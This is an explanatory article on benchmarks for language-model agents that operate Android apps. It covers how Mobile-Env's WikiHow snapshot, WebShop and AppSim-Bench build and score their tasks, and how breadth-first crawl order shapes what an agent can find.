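# Benchmarks for language-model agents that operate smartphone apps: building tasks from website content and scoring the agents

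## What a smartphone-agent benchmark consists of

A smartphone-agent benchmark is a standard test for agents, software that operates a phone on someone's behalf. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the code that passes the current screen to the model and carries out the action in the model's reply. The agent receives an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to find a particular article, and taps, types and scrolls through the phone's apps. The benchmark supplies the phone, a set of tasks, a success check for each task (the rule that decides whether the agent reached the goal) and a score, usually the success rate, which is the share of tasks whose check the agent met. One attempt at one task is an episode. It ends in success, in failure, or at the step limit, the number of actions after which the harness stops the agent and counts a failure.

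The phone is normally an emulator, a program that runs a complete Android system on an ordinary computer. A builder can reset an emulator to the same state before every episode, which is hard to do with a physical phone, and an agent's mistakes on it do no real harm. However, an emulator lacks some phone hardware, such as a flashlight. Some apps also won't start, because most Android apps target the ARM processors found in phones, while emulators usually run on PC processors. This limits which apps a benchmark can include.

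Mobile-Env, a toolkit from a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is a good running example because its developers documented in detail how they built it. Their main test uses the app of WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. The app fetches its articles from the internet, so the developers stored a copy of the site's pages and served it to the app. They then generated several thousand tasks of one family, in which the agent searches for an article, opens it, and goes on to something related to it.

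Mobile-Env first appeared in May 2023, with revised versions in June 2023, February 2024 and June 2024. The tasks and results differ between versions, so a figure attributed to Mobile-Env is hard to interpret without its date. The June 2023 version tested whether four language models could manage several steps in a row when they received the screen as text, without images. By June 2024, the stated aim was trustworthy and repeatable testing. The benchmark then combined a fixed set of WikiHow tasks with a second set in various real apps, and the models tested included GPT-4V, which accepts images.

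### Two descriptions of one screen

A harness can describe an Android screen to a model with a screenshot or with the view hierarchy. The view hierarchy is the tree of text fields, buttons and images that Android reports for the current screen, mainly for accessibility tools such as screen readers.

A model that reads only text needs the tree, but the raw tree is long and consists mostly of elements that only hold other elements. The harness in the June 2023 WikiHow test therefore kept only the visible leaves, meaning elements with nothing nested inside them, and rewrote each as a line of simplified HTML, the markup language of web pages. A text label became a paragraph tag, a button a button tag, a picture an image tag, an editable field an input tag, and anything else a generic "div". The harness also numbered the elements so that the model could refer to them. The team chose HTML because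 language models are trained on so much of it. When the team removed the tags and ran the same words together as plain text, GPT-3.5 could hardly use the screen.

On WikiHow's home screen, the conversion leaves five lines: a menu button, a logo, a search button, the status bar background, and an element of the class "webView" with no text in it. The page itself is inside that last element, so any articles it displays are missing from the HTML the model reads. Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Android in the Wild*, a large collection of recorded phone use, gave gaps of this kind as a reason to work from screenshots alone. They noted that the view hierarchy does not capture web pages embedded in an app or graphics drawn directly on a canvas, and that it is often poor or missing because few users rely on it. On WikiHow's search results, however, the same conversion yields every title, view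 count and date as a separate element.

Screenshots are also faster to fetch. On the Shanghai team's computer, a screenshot took about 20 microseconds, while the view hierarchy took two to three seconds. But with a screenshot, the model must recognise a magnifying glass as a search button and say where it is on the screen. If an agent working from pixels fails, it may have misjudged a position, whereas an agent working from HTML may fail because it never received the element it needed.

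### From CLICK(4) to a finger on the glass

Whatever commands an agent is given, the phone receives them as touchscreen input. *AndroidEnv* (Toyama, Hamel and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind platform that connected learning agents to an emulated phone, represented this input as a position (x, y), with both coordinates between 0 and 1, and one of three action types: TOUCH, LIFT or REPEAT. A touch followed by a lift in the same place makes a tap, and a series of touches along a line makes a scroll. An agent that chooses raw actions at random will seldom produce either gesture, which made the platform hard for the agents of the time.

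Mobile-Env keeps TOUCH and LIFT and adds TEXT, for typing. The WikiHow agent works one level higher, with commands that refer to numbered elements. Suppose the model replies CLICK(4). The harness finds element 4 on the current screen, computes the centre *c* of the rectangle that the element occupies, and sends:

CLICK(4) → TOUCH(*c*), TOUCH(*c*), TOUCH(*c*), LIFT

The command INPUT(2, hide gauges) becomes a click on element 2, followed by entering the text piece by piece and pressing Enter. SCROLL becomes ten touches that slide across the middle 60% of the screen, followed by a lift.

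The harness renumbers the elements on every screen, so each number is valid only for that screen. A worked example in ChatGPT's prompt showed the search button as element 2, and ChatGPT then chose element 2 on a page where the button was element 1. A person would recognize the button by its magnifying-glass icon, so the mistake is partly due to the numbering scheme.

The action space is the full list of commands the agent may use, and it affects how hard the test is. The WikiHow agent had three commands: CLICK, INPUT and SCROLL. It had no Back button, so after opening the wrong article it had to find a way out using the elements on the screen. It also could not declare a task finished, so the platform decided when an episode ended.

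More recent designs offer a wider range of actions. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well phone agents serve a particular user's preferences, allows thirteen. Most of the touch actions take screen coordinates instead of element numbers. The agent can also press Home or Back, wait for the screen to update, answer in words, ask the user a question, and mark the task complete or infeasible. Because it can end the task itself, it can stop too early, which the WikiHow agent could not do.

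### The interaction loop in symbols

Chen and colleagues formulate phone use as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step while seeing only part of its situation. It has five components, (S, O, A, T, R):

- S is the set of states. A state *s* is everything that is true of the phone at one moment, including stored files, settings and apps running out of sight.
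- O is the set of observations. An observation *o* is what the harness passes to the agent: the instruction and a screenshot or its HTML equivalent.
- A is the action space.
- T is the transition function, T: S × A → S, which gives the next state for each state and action.
- R, the reward, is a function S × A → {0, 1}, with the value 1 when the task is complete.

For a plain instruction *g*, one turn of the loop at step *t* is

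*aₜ* ~ π(*a* | *g*, *oₜ*, *hₜ*), then *sₜ₊₁* = T(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)

Here π is the agent's policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action, and *hₜ* is the record of the steps so far. The history matters in practice because when a click has no effect, the screen stays the same, and a model without a record of its actions gets the same input again. When the Shanghai team removed the history in a test with GPT-3.5, the agent repeated a wrong action more often and seemed unable to stop.

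The expression for T assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. A real phone violates this assumption in at least two ways. First, Android runs in real time and, as Toyama and colleagues stress, does not pause while the agent deliberates, so an unexpectedly slow agent can turn an intended tap into a long press. The delay probably does little harm on a page of static text, but it could change the outcome in an app with timers or notifications. Second, an app connected to its real servers can respond differently to the same tap on different days, unless the builder includes those servers in the state or disconnects the app from them.

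### Recordings, in which nothing responds

Much of the research on phone agents has used recorded datasets instead of a running phone. The best-known is *Android in the Wild*. Rawles and colleagues asked people to carry out instructions on emulators with a mouse and keyboard, while AndroidEnv logged the screen and the touches ten times a second. They stored each gesture as a start point and an end point, and counted it as a tap if the two points were nearly the same. The dataset has 715,142 episodes covering 30,378 distinct instructions, 159 apps and at least 198 websites. About 87% of the episodes come from 306 instructions for Google's own apps, so the total overstates the variety.

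In trace matching, an evaluator gives the agent a stored screen from such a recording, asks for the next action, and compares the reply with what the person did. This method takes few resources, needs no emulator, and can cover more apps than anyone could keep running.

Its weakness is that the recording contains only one path. Suppose the person found an article through the search box and the agent proposes to open the menu and browse. The menu may well lead to the same article, but the recording doesn't show what happens next, and the evaluator counts the action as an error. The method can also overstate an agent's ability. At each step the evaluator presents the next screen on the person's path, whatever the agent chose, so the agent never has to recover from a wrong turn. A high share of matching actions is therefore weak evidence that the agent could finish a task.

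In an interactive test, the agent's actions change the state of a running phone. AndroidEnv offered this in 2021, with more than 100 tasks in roughly 30 apps. It was designed for reinforcement-learning agents, which improve by trial and error from numerical rewards, not for language-model agents, and many of its tasks were games. In their experiments, Toyama and colleagues shrank the screen to 80 by 120 pixels, which is enough detail to catch a falling ball but too little to read an article's title.

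A task in AndroidEnv is a file that specifies how to set up the phone, when to reset it and how to compute the reward. Mobile-Env uses the same file format and adds natural-language instructions. AndroidWorld (2024) and *KnowU-Bench* are also interactive, and AndroidWorld uses programs to check results on an emulated phone. Recordings are still useful for training, and Rawles and colleagues suggested AndroidEnv for evaluating agents trained on their recordings.

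### One episode: hiding ear gauges

One WikiHow task has two stages. The agent must first search for an article on how to hide gauges, the plugs and rings that people wear in stretched earlobes, and then open "How to Hide Gauges".

The harness resets the emulator and opens the app. The first observation is the five-line home screen, with the blank box where the page should be. The search button is still present as element 2, so the correct reply is INPUT(2, hide gauges). The harness taps the button, types "hide gauges" and presses Enter.

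The app now lists the search results, and the harness adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to access the named article. The results follow a regular pattern. In the search for "do ruby rose hair", element 3 was the top title, "How to Do Ruby Rose Hair", elements 4 to 10 held its view count, its date, a note that an expert was co-author and the dots between them, and element 11 was the next title. The agent has to find the line that matches "How to Hide Gauges" and click its number, which would be 3 if the article is first in a list with the same pattern. This opens the article and completes the task. Other tasks continue from this point. In the one about ruby rose hair, the agent must then go to WikiHow's about page.

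With no mistakes, this can take as few as two actions, but the agent can go wrong as early as the search. In a different WikiHow episode, the agent typed keywords that didn't bring up the target article, then entered the same keywords again and never tried others. In the June 2023 test, the first step of the gauges task was also one of the two worked examples in the prompt, and element 2 in that example misled ChatGPT.

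Even an episode this small requires the builder to make many decisions. The builder chooses how the agent sees the screen and which commands it can use. The search must return something, so the builder needs either the real website or a stored copy, and a copy should include enough pages that a wrong click also leads somewhere. The builder picks the article and any stages that follow it, or writes a program to do so several thousand times, then decides how to word the request and whether to reveal it all at once. Scoring needs one rule for checking that the agent opened the right article and another for tasks that end in a written answer. The builder also sets the step limit and decides how much credit, if any, to give an agent that finds the article in the search results but never opens it. Finally, the builder chooses the apps, and any claim about phones in general will depend on that choice.

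## Fixing the content of an online app

When an app loads its content from the internet, two agents given the same instruction can face different tasks, because the screens may vary with the day, the place and the account. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of search suggestions that varied between runs or devices, which could affect what an agent taps next. If one agent succeeds on Monday and another fails on Thursday, the difference in their scores may come partly from the content.

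A builder can respond in four main ways:

| Option | Where the content comes from | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live app | The company's real servers | Current content and the full app | Nobody can repeat the test exactly |
| Snapshot | Stored copies of the servers' responses | Real content that stays the same | The copy is incomplete and grows old |
| Offline app | Data on the phone itself | A reset restores everything | Few popular apps work this way |
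| Simulated app | Data that the builder writes for a rebuilt app | Control over every screen and record | The rebuilt app may differ from the original |

### Live apps and offline apps

*MobiBench* (2025) points out that advertisements, pop-ups, cached user data and app updates can all change how a live app behaves between runs. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a test of agents in 80 Chinese apps, gives a rough idea of how much updates matter. Its developers recorded each app's version and tried the latest versions two months later. Interface changes moved agents' scores by no more than 5%. That is tolerable for a rough estimate of an agent's ability, but too much for a ranking as close as AppSim-Bench's, where less than one percentage point separated the four best models.

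Live apps also limit what an agent can safely do. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark that rules out payments, orders and account changes, because the agent may be working in a real app. Such a test can check whether an agent reaches the checkout, but not whether it can complete a purchase.

The second task set in *Mobile-Env* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), called the open-world set, has 74 tasks in live apps such as the film database IMDB and the Chinese food-delivery service Ele.me. One task asks for a takeaway that can arrive within 30 minutes, so the right choice depends on the address, the time and which restaurants are open. The developers say that they did not keep the online data fixed, so these tasks are not reproducible.

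GPT-4 completed 43.24% of the open-world tasks and the open-weight model LLaMA-3-70B completed 40.54%. The difference is two tasks, which changes in the live content could explain. On the WikiHow snapshot, LLaMA-3-70B scored higher than GPT-4, 47.33% to 43.33%. The two sets contain different tasks, so the reversal does not show that live content distorted the ranking. However, a reader can rule out different content as the explanation for the gap only on WikiHow.

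The phone must also start in the same state for every run. For 34 of the open-world tasks, the team compared agents that started inside the right app with agents that started on the home screen. GPT-4's success rate fell from 38.23% to 23.53% when it had to open the app itself. The main obstacle was that the list of apps appears only after an upward swipe.

A simpler solution is to choose apps that need no server. A basic notes app, for example, can keep all its data on the phone, so resetting the emulator also resets the content. According to *UINavBench* (2025), recent benchmarks have avoided the problem by using small sets of apps with limited effects on external databases. AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks in 20 apps, is one of the benchmarks that rely mainly on system and open-source apps. Another reason to use such apps, according to Feng and colleagues, is that benchmark builders often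 can't inspect the data a commercial app keeps on its servers, and so can't use it to check results.

The drawback is that such apps differ from the shopping, messaging and travel services that people use every day. The approach would also not work for WikiHow, whose app has to fetch its articles.

### Storing and replaying WikiHow

The WikiHow snapshot keeps the real app but replaces the server behind it. WikiHow's servers send different pages to the app and to a web browser, so the developers first had to obtain the app's version of each page. They examined the headers of the app's requests, which are lines sent with each request that describe the program making it. Their crawler, a program that downloads pages by following links, imitated those headers so that the server returned the right pages.

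The crawler started from the home page and followed only links within the same website. It saved each response in a separate file, labelled with its URL path, the part of the web address that identifies a page within a site. Each file holds the content and the headers that the server sent with it.

During a test, a proxy program called mitmproxy receives the app's requests and answers them in place of the internet. When the agent opens an article, the proxy finds the file with the matching path and returns it. It also refreshes the timestamps, presumably so the app does not treat a response from 2022 as out of date. The builder must first make the app accept the proxy as a substitute for the real server, and no single method works for every app.

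The crawl ran from July 6 to August 18, 2022 and collected 856,045 resources, including 107,448 distinct pages as well as images and other media. They take up about 88 GiB. Because the crawl lasted six weeks, the copy shows different pages as they were on different dates. For example, an editor could have changed a page after the crawler saved it but before the crawler reached another page that linked to it.

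Zhang and colleagues call a page static if it does not depend on what the user has just entered. The home page, articles and author pages are static, even though their recommendations, visit counts and ratings may change from day to day on the real site. The snapshot keeps these details as they were when the crawler saved the page. A dynamic page depends on the user's input, and the main example is a page of search results.

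The proxy can thus be described as a function F from requests to responses:

- F(*u*) = D[*u*] for a static page with path *u*
- F(*q*) = P(E(*q*)) for a search with the words *q*

D is the stored collection, E is a substitute search engine that returns a list of articles, and P is a template that turns the list into a results page. Apart from the refreshed timestamps, F does not depend on the date, the location or the agent's identity, so two agents that open the same article or type the same search get the same content.

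### Rebuilding the search engine

An agent can type almost any search, so the developers could not store the results in advance. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a billion three-word searches. The developers instead indexed the titles of the crawled articles with Pyserini, an open-source search toolkit. They also replaced the list of results on a real page from the WikiHow app with a blank slot. For each search, Pyserini finds matching articles and the proxy inserts them into the slot.

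This approach came from *WebShop*, a simulated online shop. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 1,181,436 products from Amazon and paid people to write 12,087 shopping requests. An agent searches for products, compares them, selects options such as size or colour, and buys one. The shop's search engine also uses Pyserini, with a standard ranking formula called BM25. BM25 scores a text higher when it contains more of the query's words, gives rare words extra weight, and adjusts for length. The index covers each product's title, description, overview and options. Each search returns up to 50 products, and the same search always returns the same list.

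WebShop can accept more than one product as correct. A request specifies a set of attributes *U*att, a set of options *U*opt and a maximum price. If the chosen product has attributes *Y*att and options *Y*opt, the agent's reward is

*r* = *r*type × (|*U*att ∩ *Y*att| + |*U*opt ∩ *Y*opt| + *p*) / (|*U*att| + |*U*opt| + 1)

The vertical bars count the items in a set, and *p* is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The factor *r*type lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product. Suppose a request names a colour, a price limit and two attributes. An agent that gets only the colour wrong earns 3/4, but the episode counts as a success only if *r* = 1.

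This flexibility lets WebShop work fairly well with a weak search engine. When Yao and colleagues used the full text of each request as the query, the product the writer had been shown was missing from all 50 results more than half the time. They also let a program with access to the hidden scoring data try every result with every combination of options. With the same kind of query, the program got full marks on 85.4% of the requests, so a suitable substitute was usually available. But a WikiHow task names a particular article. If the search doesn't return it, the agent must try other words or find it by browsing.

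Yao and colleagues also tested their agents on the real Amazon site, which gives some evidence of how a substitute search engine affects scores. Their simplest agent always searched for the full request and bought the first result. It succeeded on 9.6% of requests in WebShop and 19% on Amazon, a difference they attribute to Amazon's better search engine. An agent trained on human demonstrations scored about the same in both places, 29.1% in WebShop and 27% on Amazon. Its lead over the simplest agent was therefore about 20 percentage points in WebShop but 8 on Amazon.

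The Amazon test used only 100 requests, so each success rate has a margin of error of roughly eight or nine points. The products also differed from those in WebShop. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any rebuilt search engine, because it can favour some agents over others even when they all use it.

### Where the WikiHow snapshot falls short

Zhang and colleagues present the WikiHow tasks as truly reproducible and comparable. The case is strong for stored pages, since every agent reads the same articles, but weaker for search. The substitute search engine indexes only titles, so it may rank an article lower than WikiHow would if the title and the query use different words. For example, one wording of the gauges task asks how to "conceal" them, and an agent that searched for "conceal" instead of "hide" might see a different list of results.

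The ranking of search results can affect whether an agent succeeds. In one episode, GPT-4 was told to open "How to Cook Filet Mignon", but it found no exact match in the results and chose "How to Grill Filet Mignon" instead. The correct article may have been further down the list, or the search may have missed it. GPT-4 was partly at fault because it could have looked further or searched again, but it might well have succeeded if WikiHow's own search engine had put the right article first.

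The small index, by contrast, makes the tasks easier. WikiHow had more than 340,000 articles, of which the team collected about 100,000. The task generator drew its target articles from the crawled pages, but many similar articles were left out of the index. With fewer plausible wrong answers in the results, an agent can more easily choose the right title. If the crawler had chosen pages at random, about three in ten similar articles would be in the snapshot. It favoured pages near the home page, so the true proportion could be higher or lower for a given topic. No comparison with the live site shows whether the small index helps agents more than the poorer ranking hurts them.

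Actions that should change data on a server pose another problem. Of the 150 test tasks, 16 end with the agent rating a WikiHow article. On the real site, the app would send the rating to WikiHow, which would record it, but the snapshot has no such record to update. Zhang and colleagues explain how the proxy returns stored pages and search results, but not how it responds to a rating. The benchmark can still detect that an agent pressed the right button. It can't confirm that a rating would have reached the server, and a later visit to the page would show the old total.

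This is a minor gap for WikiHow, because most tasks involve finding and reading content. It would be much more serious in a shopping app, where an order should change the basket, the stock and the order history, because saved responses can't keep those pages consistent with each other.

Finally, the snapshot ties the test to an old version of the app. A newer version might request pages at different addresses or expect them in another format, and the stored files would no longer match. The developers therefore supply a specific copy of the app and recommend Android 11, which ran the widest range of phone apps on their emulator. Researchers can then compare an agent from 2026 with one from 2024, but both use WikiHow as it was in the summer of 2022, so their scores are a weaker guide to performance on the current app.

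### Simulated apps: AppSim-Bench

A simulated app avoids the problem with ratings and orders because it has its own working database. AppSim-Bench contains 17 such apps, modelled on popular services including WeChat, Amazon, Uber Eats and YouTube. They run on Android and support 557 tasks, which the team based on examples of everyday phone use from 15 volunteers. Among other simulations, AppWorld has agents write code instead of tapping a screen, and MobileGym is mainly for large-scale training.

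For each app, the developers first decide which data the tasks require. Their version of WeChat, for instance, stores a user's name, picture and status, but not the time of the last login. They then map the pages and the links between them. A coding agent writes a first version from this plan and screenshots of the real app, and people run it and correct its mistakes. The team also adds logs of events such as a sent message or a completed order, so that a program can check the outcome.

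To fix the Uber Eats copy, reviewers went through ten pages an average of 2.3 times each, which took two hours and 22 minutes. They replaced missing images, corrected quantities in the basket and made stores on the map clickable. They also tested the scoring program by completing tasks correctly and failing them on purpose, and found no wrong verdicts. Before each task, the harness clears the app and restores the same starting data.

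To test whether the copies look realistic, Feng and colleagues asked seven people to compare matching images from real and simulated apps and either identify the real one or say they were undecided. The participants were undecided in 46.3% of 510 judgments of single screenshots and 35.7% of 255 judgments of screenshot sequences.

The team takes this as evidence of high visual fidelity, but when participants did make a choice, they picked the real app 81% of the time for single screenshots and 85% for sequences, compared with 50% for guessing. The copies therefore look similar to the originals, but people can often tell them apart. These visual differences may matter little to an agent that only has to find the right button. Differences in how the apps behave are more likely to affect its score.

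One such difference occurs when an agent leaves the part of the app that the tasks require. The simulation then shows a message that the page is under development, which could help the agent by revealing its mistake early. In the real app, the agent would see an ordinary page and might continue in the wrong direction.

Feng and colleagues looked for this effect in 654 runs, covering three models and six apps. In 28 runs, or 4.28%, the agent saw the message and still succeeded. They treat this as an upper limit on the benefit, since some agents would have recovered without help. The possible effect is larger as a share of successful runs. The published results for each app show 244 successes across the three models, so the 28 cases make up about 11% of them. For GPT-5 the share was about 20%, and in the Uber Eats copy it was seven successes out of ten. The message may therefore have noticeably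 raised some scores.

The main experiment tested 19 agents, with a limit of 50 steps per task. This table gives the success rates, in percent, of the four best agents and of MobileAgent-v3.5, the best of the four agents trained specifically to operate screens. Task length is the number of steps a person needed.

| Agent | All tasks | Up to 5 steps | 6–10 steps | 11 or more steps | Chinese apps | English apps |
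|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.27 | 58.87 | 54.29 | 28.15 | 60.07 | 40.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.91 | 56.38 | 52.86 | 33.33 | 60.07 | 39.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.73 | 59.22 | 52.14 | 27.41 | 58.66 | 40.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.55 | 56.74 | 52.86 | 31.11 | 59.36 | 39.42 |
| MobileAgent-v3.5 | 31.42 | 41.49 | 26.43 | 15.56 | 35.34 | 27.37 |

The top four agents differed by four tasks out of 557. Fixing the app's content removes one source of uncertainty, but the differences are still too small to show which agent is best. The effect of task length is much clearer, because all 19 agents did worse on longer tasks.

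For 159 of the tasks (28.55%), no agent succeeded. One of these tasks was to find the total price of the three most expensive items in a long Amazon basket. The correct answer was $3,118.98, but every total the agents gave was too low, which suggests that they stopped scrolling before the end of the list. Agents also tended to get stuck. About a fifth of all runs reached the 50-step limit, and in 83% of those the agent had repeated the same action at least three times in a row.

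Misread screens seem to cause few of the failures on tasks with numbers. The team examined 1,287 steps from such failures in the copy of JD, a Chinese shopping app, and found one reading error. The team concluded that the models usually read the values correctly but then made mistakes in counting, comparing or calculating. The audit covered three models in one app, so results could differ for weaker agents or other apps.

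The gap of about 20 points between Chinese and English apps is harder to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro completed 81.25% of the tasks in WeChat, but no agent completed more than 12.5% in WhatsApp, which is also a messaging app. Long tasks make up a similar share of both sets, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The WhatsApp tasks may be harder in other ways, or something in the simulated app may hinder agents. A low score in a simulated app can reflect how the app was built as well as the agent's ability.

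The team deliberately left out live feeds, personalised recommendations, slow connections and loading failures. Its databases are also smaller and tidier than the records a real user builds up over years. The WikiHow snapshot has gaps, but it lets an agent search about 100,000 articles that people wrote for other people, whereas an agent in a simulated shop can find only the products the builder added.

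## Crawl order as a model of exploration

The WikiHow snapshot holds about 100,000 of the site's more than 340,000 articles, so the order in which the crawler downloaded pages affects what an agent can find. Zhang and colleagues used a breadth-first crawl, which downloads the home page, then all pages one link away, then all pages two links away, and so on. They chose this order to imitate how people and agents browse, and they argue that the stored pages are sufficient for an agent exploring the app. The order makes missing pages less likely for an agent that follows links from the home page, but it helps much less with search, which is how every WikiHow task starts.

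### A crawl of ten pages

A website can be treated as a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of pages and E is the set of links. A link (*u*, *v*) leads from page *u* to page *v*. The graph is directed because *v* need not link back to *u*. The depth *d*(*v*) of a page *v* is the smallest number of links a visitor must follow to reach it from the home page.

A breadth-first crawler keeps a queue of pages that it has discovered but not yet downloaded. With a budget of B pages, it works as follows:

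```
queue  = [home page]
seen   = {home page}
stored = {}
while queue is not empty and stored has fewer than B pages:
    page = remove the first item from queue
    download page and add it to stored
    for each link on page, from top to bottom:
        if the link stays on the site and is not in seen:
            add the link to seen
            add the link to the end of queue
```

The crawler adds new pages to the end of the queue, so it downloads every page at one depth before starting on the next. If it took the newest page from the queue instead of the oldest, it would crawl depth-first, following one branch of the site as far as it goes before trying another.

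The table shows an invented site of ten pages and a breadth-first crawl with a budget of seven.

| Page | Depth | Links to | Download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | Cooking, Style, About | 1st |
| Cooking | 1 | Boil Eggs, Grill Steak | 2nd |
| Style | 1 | Hide Gauges, Dye Hair | 3rd |
| About | 1 | Home | 4th |
| Boil Eggs | 2 | Grill Steak | 5th |
| Grill Steak | 2 | Cooking | 6th |
| Hide Gauges | 2 | Dye Hair, Ann | 7th |
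| Dye Hair | 2 | Style, Ann | Not stored |
| Ann (an author) | 3 | Hide Gauges, Tie Scarf | Not stored |
| Tie Scarf | 4 | Ann | Not stored |

When the budget runs out, Dye Hair and Ann are still in the queue. The crawler never discovers Tie Scarf, because the only link to it is on Ann's page. The seven stored pages contain 12 links. Three of them, one on Style and both links on Hide Gauges, lead to missing pages.

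### What the order guarantees

Let D be the deepest level that the crawler finished. The snapshot then contains every page with *d*(*v*) ≤ D. An agent that starts at the home page and follows *j* links is at depth *j* or less, so it can't reach a missing page within D links. In the example, D is 1, so an agent can open any link on the home page, but its second click may lead to a missing page.

This guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its links. It applies equally to an agent that follows a single path down and one that opens every link on the home page first. The snapshot can therefore cover an agent's movements even if the crawler explored the site in a different order.

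The crawl order guarantees nothing beyond D. Even if the crawler finishes a level, pages on that level may link to pages it never stored.

Zhang and colleagues also say that breadth-first order gives the largest coverage of an agent's exploration. This is true if coverage means the number of links an agent can safely follow from the home page, but it can be false by other measures. With the same budget of seven pages, a depth-first crawl of the example site would store Home, About, Style, Dye Hair, Ann, Tie Scarf and Hide Gauges. Only one of the 13 links on those pages would lead to a missing page. But that link is on the home page, and the snapshot would contain no recipes.

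### Testing the argument for WikiHow

The argument for the WikiHow crawl has three steps:

1. People and agents start at the home page.
2. They reach other pages by following links.
3. A breadth-first crawl from the home page therefore stores the pages they are likely to reach.

The first premise is true of the benchmark because the harness opens the app at its home page. It is less certain for people, who may also reach an article from a web search or a shared link.

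The second premise is the weak one because all 150 WikiHow tasks begin with a search, which can take an agent to an article at any depth. The rebuilt search engine lists only articles that the crawler stored, so the article should open. But if the article *a* is at depth *d*(*a*), the guarantee covers only the next D − *d*(*a*) links, which is none for an article at depth D. In the example, an agent that searches for "hide gauges" arrives at a page where both links are broken.

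This could affect many tasks, because on a site that branches widely, most of the stored pages will be near the edge of the crawl. Suppose every WikiHow page led to 50 pages that the crawler had not yet seen. The home page and the first two levels would hold 2,551 pages, and the third would hold 125,000. A crawl of 107,448 pages, the size of the WikiHow snapshot, would end partway through the third level, with about 98% of the stored pages in that level. Real pages share many of their links, so the actual crawl probably went deeper, and the proportion at the edge may be lower. Still, a task generator that picks articles from the whole snapshot will often pick one whose links the crawler did not follow before it stopped.

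The generator also partly protects against missing pages by drawing its targets from the crawled pages and requiring each page in a task to link directly to the next. An agent that makes no mistakes should therefore stay mostly within the snapshot, so missing pages matter mainly when an agent navigates to the wrong page.

To find an article in a WikiHow category, an agent may have to scroll through a long list. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often stopped scrolling and clicked on something else to try to reach the target sooner. If that link leads to a missing page, the agent may lose a step or get stuck, but it could also benefit from the early warning that it has made a wrong turn, as with the "under development" message in AppSim-Bench. Missing pages could therefore raise or lower the score.

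Later in a task, an agent can also search instead of browsing. If told to open another article by the same author, for example, it can search for the title rather than look through the author's page. Few of the models tested did so, but a more capable agent might do so regularly, and its route would then have little to do with the links the crawler followed.

Breadth-first order is an unrealistic description of how people browse, even when they don't use search. A person browsing this way would open every link on the home page before opening any link on the pages behind it. The WikiHow harness stops an agent after 15 steps, so on a home page with more than 15 links, an agent that imitated the crawler would never get past the first level. Breadth-first order is better understood as a rule for deciding which pages to store.

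*Measuring the Search Effectiveness of a Breadth-First Crawl* (Fetterly, Craswell and Vinay, 2009) cites earlier work that used records of user sessions to recommend crawling websites to a depth of five. If the WikiHow crawler finished five levels, the snapshot would cover most ordinary browsing from the home page. Zhang and colleagues don't report how deep the crawler went or why it stopped.

The developers do write that the crawler requested and stored all the links. Taken literally, this would mean that it ran until the queue was empty, and that no chain of links led from the home page to the other 240,000 or so articles. No stored page would then link to a missing WikiHow page, and the edge problem would disappear. This seems unlikely for a site whose articles link to categories and authors, but it is possible, for instance if the app's category pages list only some of their articles.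 However, the developers argue that the stored data are "sufficient", which suggests that they regarded the crawl as incomplete.

Even with a complete crawl, links to other websites would not load. Some tasks require the agent to go to an article's reference list, which may well contain such links.

### Which pages an unfinished crawl favours

A crawler is more likely to discover a page early if many pages link to it. An unfinished breadth-first crawl therefore overrepresents well-linked pages.

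Kurant, Markopoulou and Thiran (2010), in *On the bias of BFS*, worked out the size of this bias for a random network, in which each node has a fixed number of links but the links connect nodes at random. Let *t* be a number that rises from 0 to 1 as the crawl proceeds. The probability that the crawler has reached a node with *k* links is

P(reached | *k*) = 1 − (1 − *t*)*ᵏ*

Each link gives the crawler another chance to discover the node, and the crawler misses it only if all *k* chances fail. Suppose half the pages on a site have two links and the other half have ten. When the crawler has stored 30% of all pages, *t* is about 0.063, and the crawler has reached about 12% of the pages with two links and 48% of those with ten. This bias shrinks as the crawl continues and disappears once the crawler has stored every page.

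Kurant and colleagues also measured the effect on Facebook, where a node is a user and a link is a friendship. In a uniform random sample of accounts, users had 94 friends on average. In 28 short breadth-first crawls, the average was 324. In a longer crawl of 1.19 million users, or 0.54% of the network, it was 286. The formula predicted 329 for that crawl, and the researchers attribute the error to Facebook not being a random network. Friends of the same person, for instance, often know each other.

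The WikiHow crawl covered a far larger share of its site, so its bias is probably much smaller. The theory also assumes that links work in both directions, as friendships do, but links between web pages often go only one way. According to Kurant and colleagues, the bias can be corrected reasonably well in very small samples and may be negligible in very large ones, but results between those extremes are hard to interpret. The WikiHow crawl, at about 30% coverage, seems to fall in between.

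Changing to depth-first order would not necessarily help. In a random network, all the common methods that visit each node only once have the same bias. *Towards Unbiased BFS Sampling* (Kurant, Markopoulou and Thiran, 2011) gives a correction for this bias, but the correction only adjusts the statistics from a crawl and can't recover pages the crawl missed.

On the web as a whole, the bias towards well-linked pages is useful. Najork and Wiener (2001), in *Breadth-first search crawling yields high-quality pages*, ran a mostly breadth-first crawl for 58 days and collected 328 million pages. They rated each page by PageRank, which scores a page highly if many high-scoring pages link to it. On a scale where the average page scores 1, pages from the first day averaged 7.04, those from the second day 2.07, and those from after the fourth week 0.59. The crawler found 91 of the top 100 pages on the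 first day.

Storing well-linked WikiHow pages first should reduce failed clicks, because an agent that clicks around the site is more likely to arrive at those pages. But the task generator draws from the same collection, so obscure articles will appear in too few tasks. If agents find those articles harder, perhaps because their titles are unusual, the success rate will be higher than for a random selection of WikiHow articles.

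### Other ways to choose the pages

A random walk follows one randomly chosen link after another and can return to pages it has already visited. It also favours well-linked pages, but this bias is easier to correct. In a network with two-way links, the walker's long-run chance of being at a node is proportional to *k*, the node's number of links, so researchers can weight each visited node by 1/*k*. On Facebook, this correction lowered the estimated average number of friends from 338 to 93.9, very close to the true figure. The correction for the longer breadth-first crawl gave 72.7.

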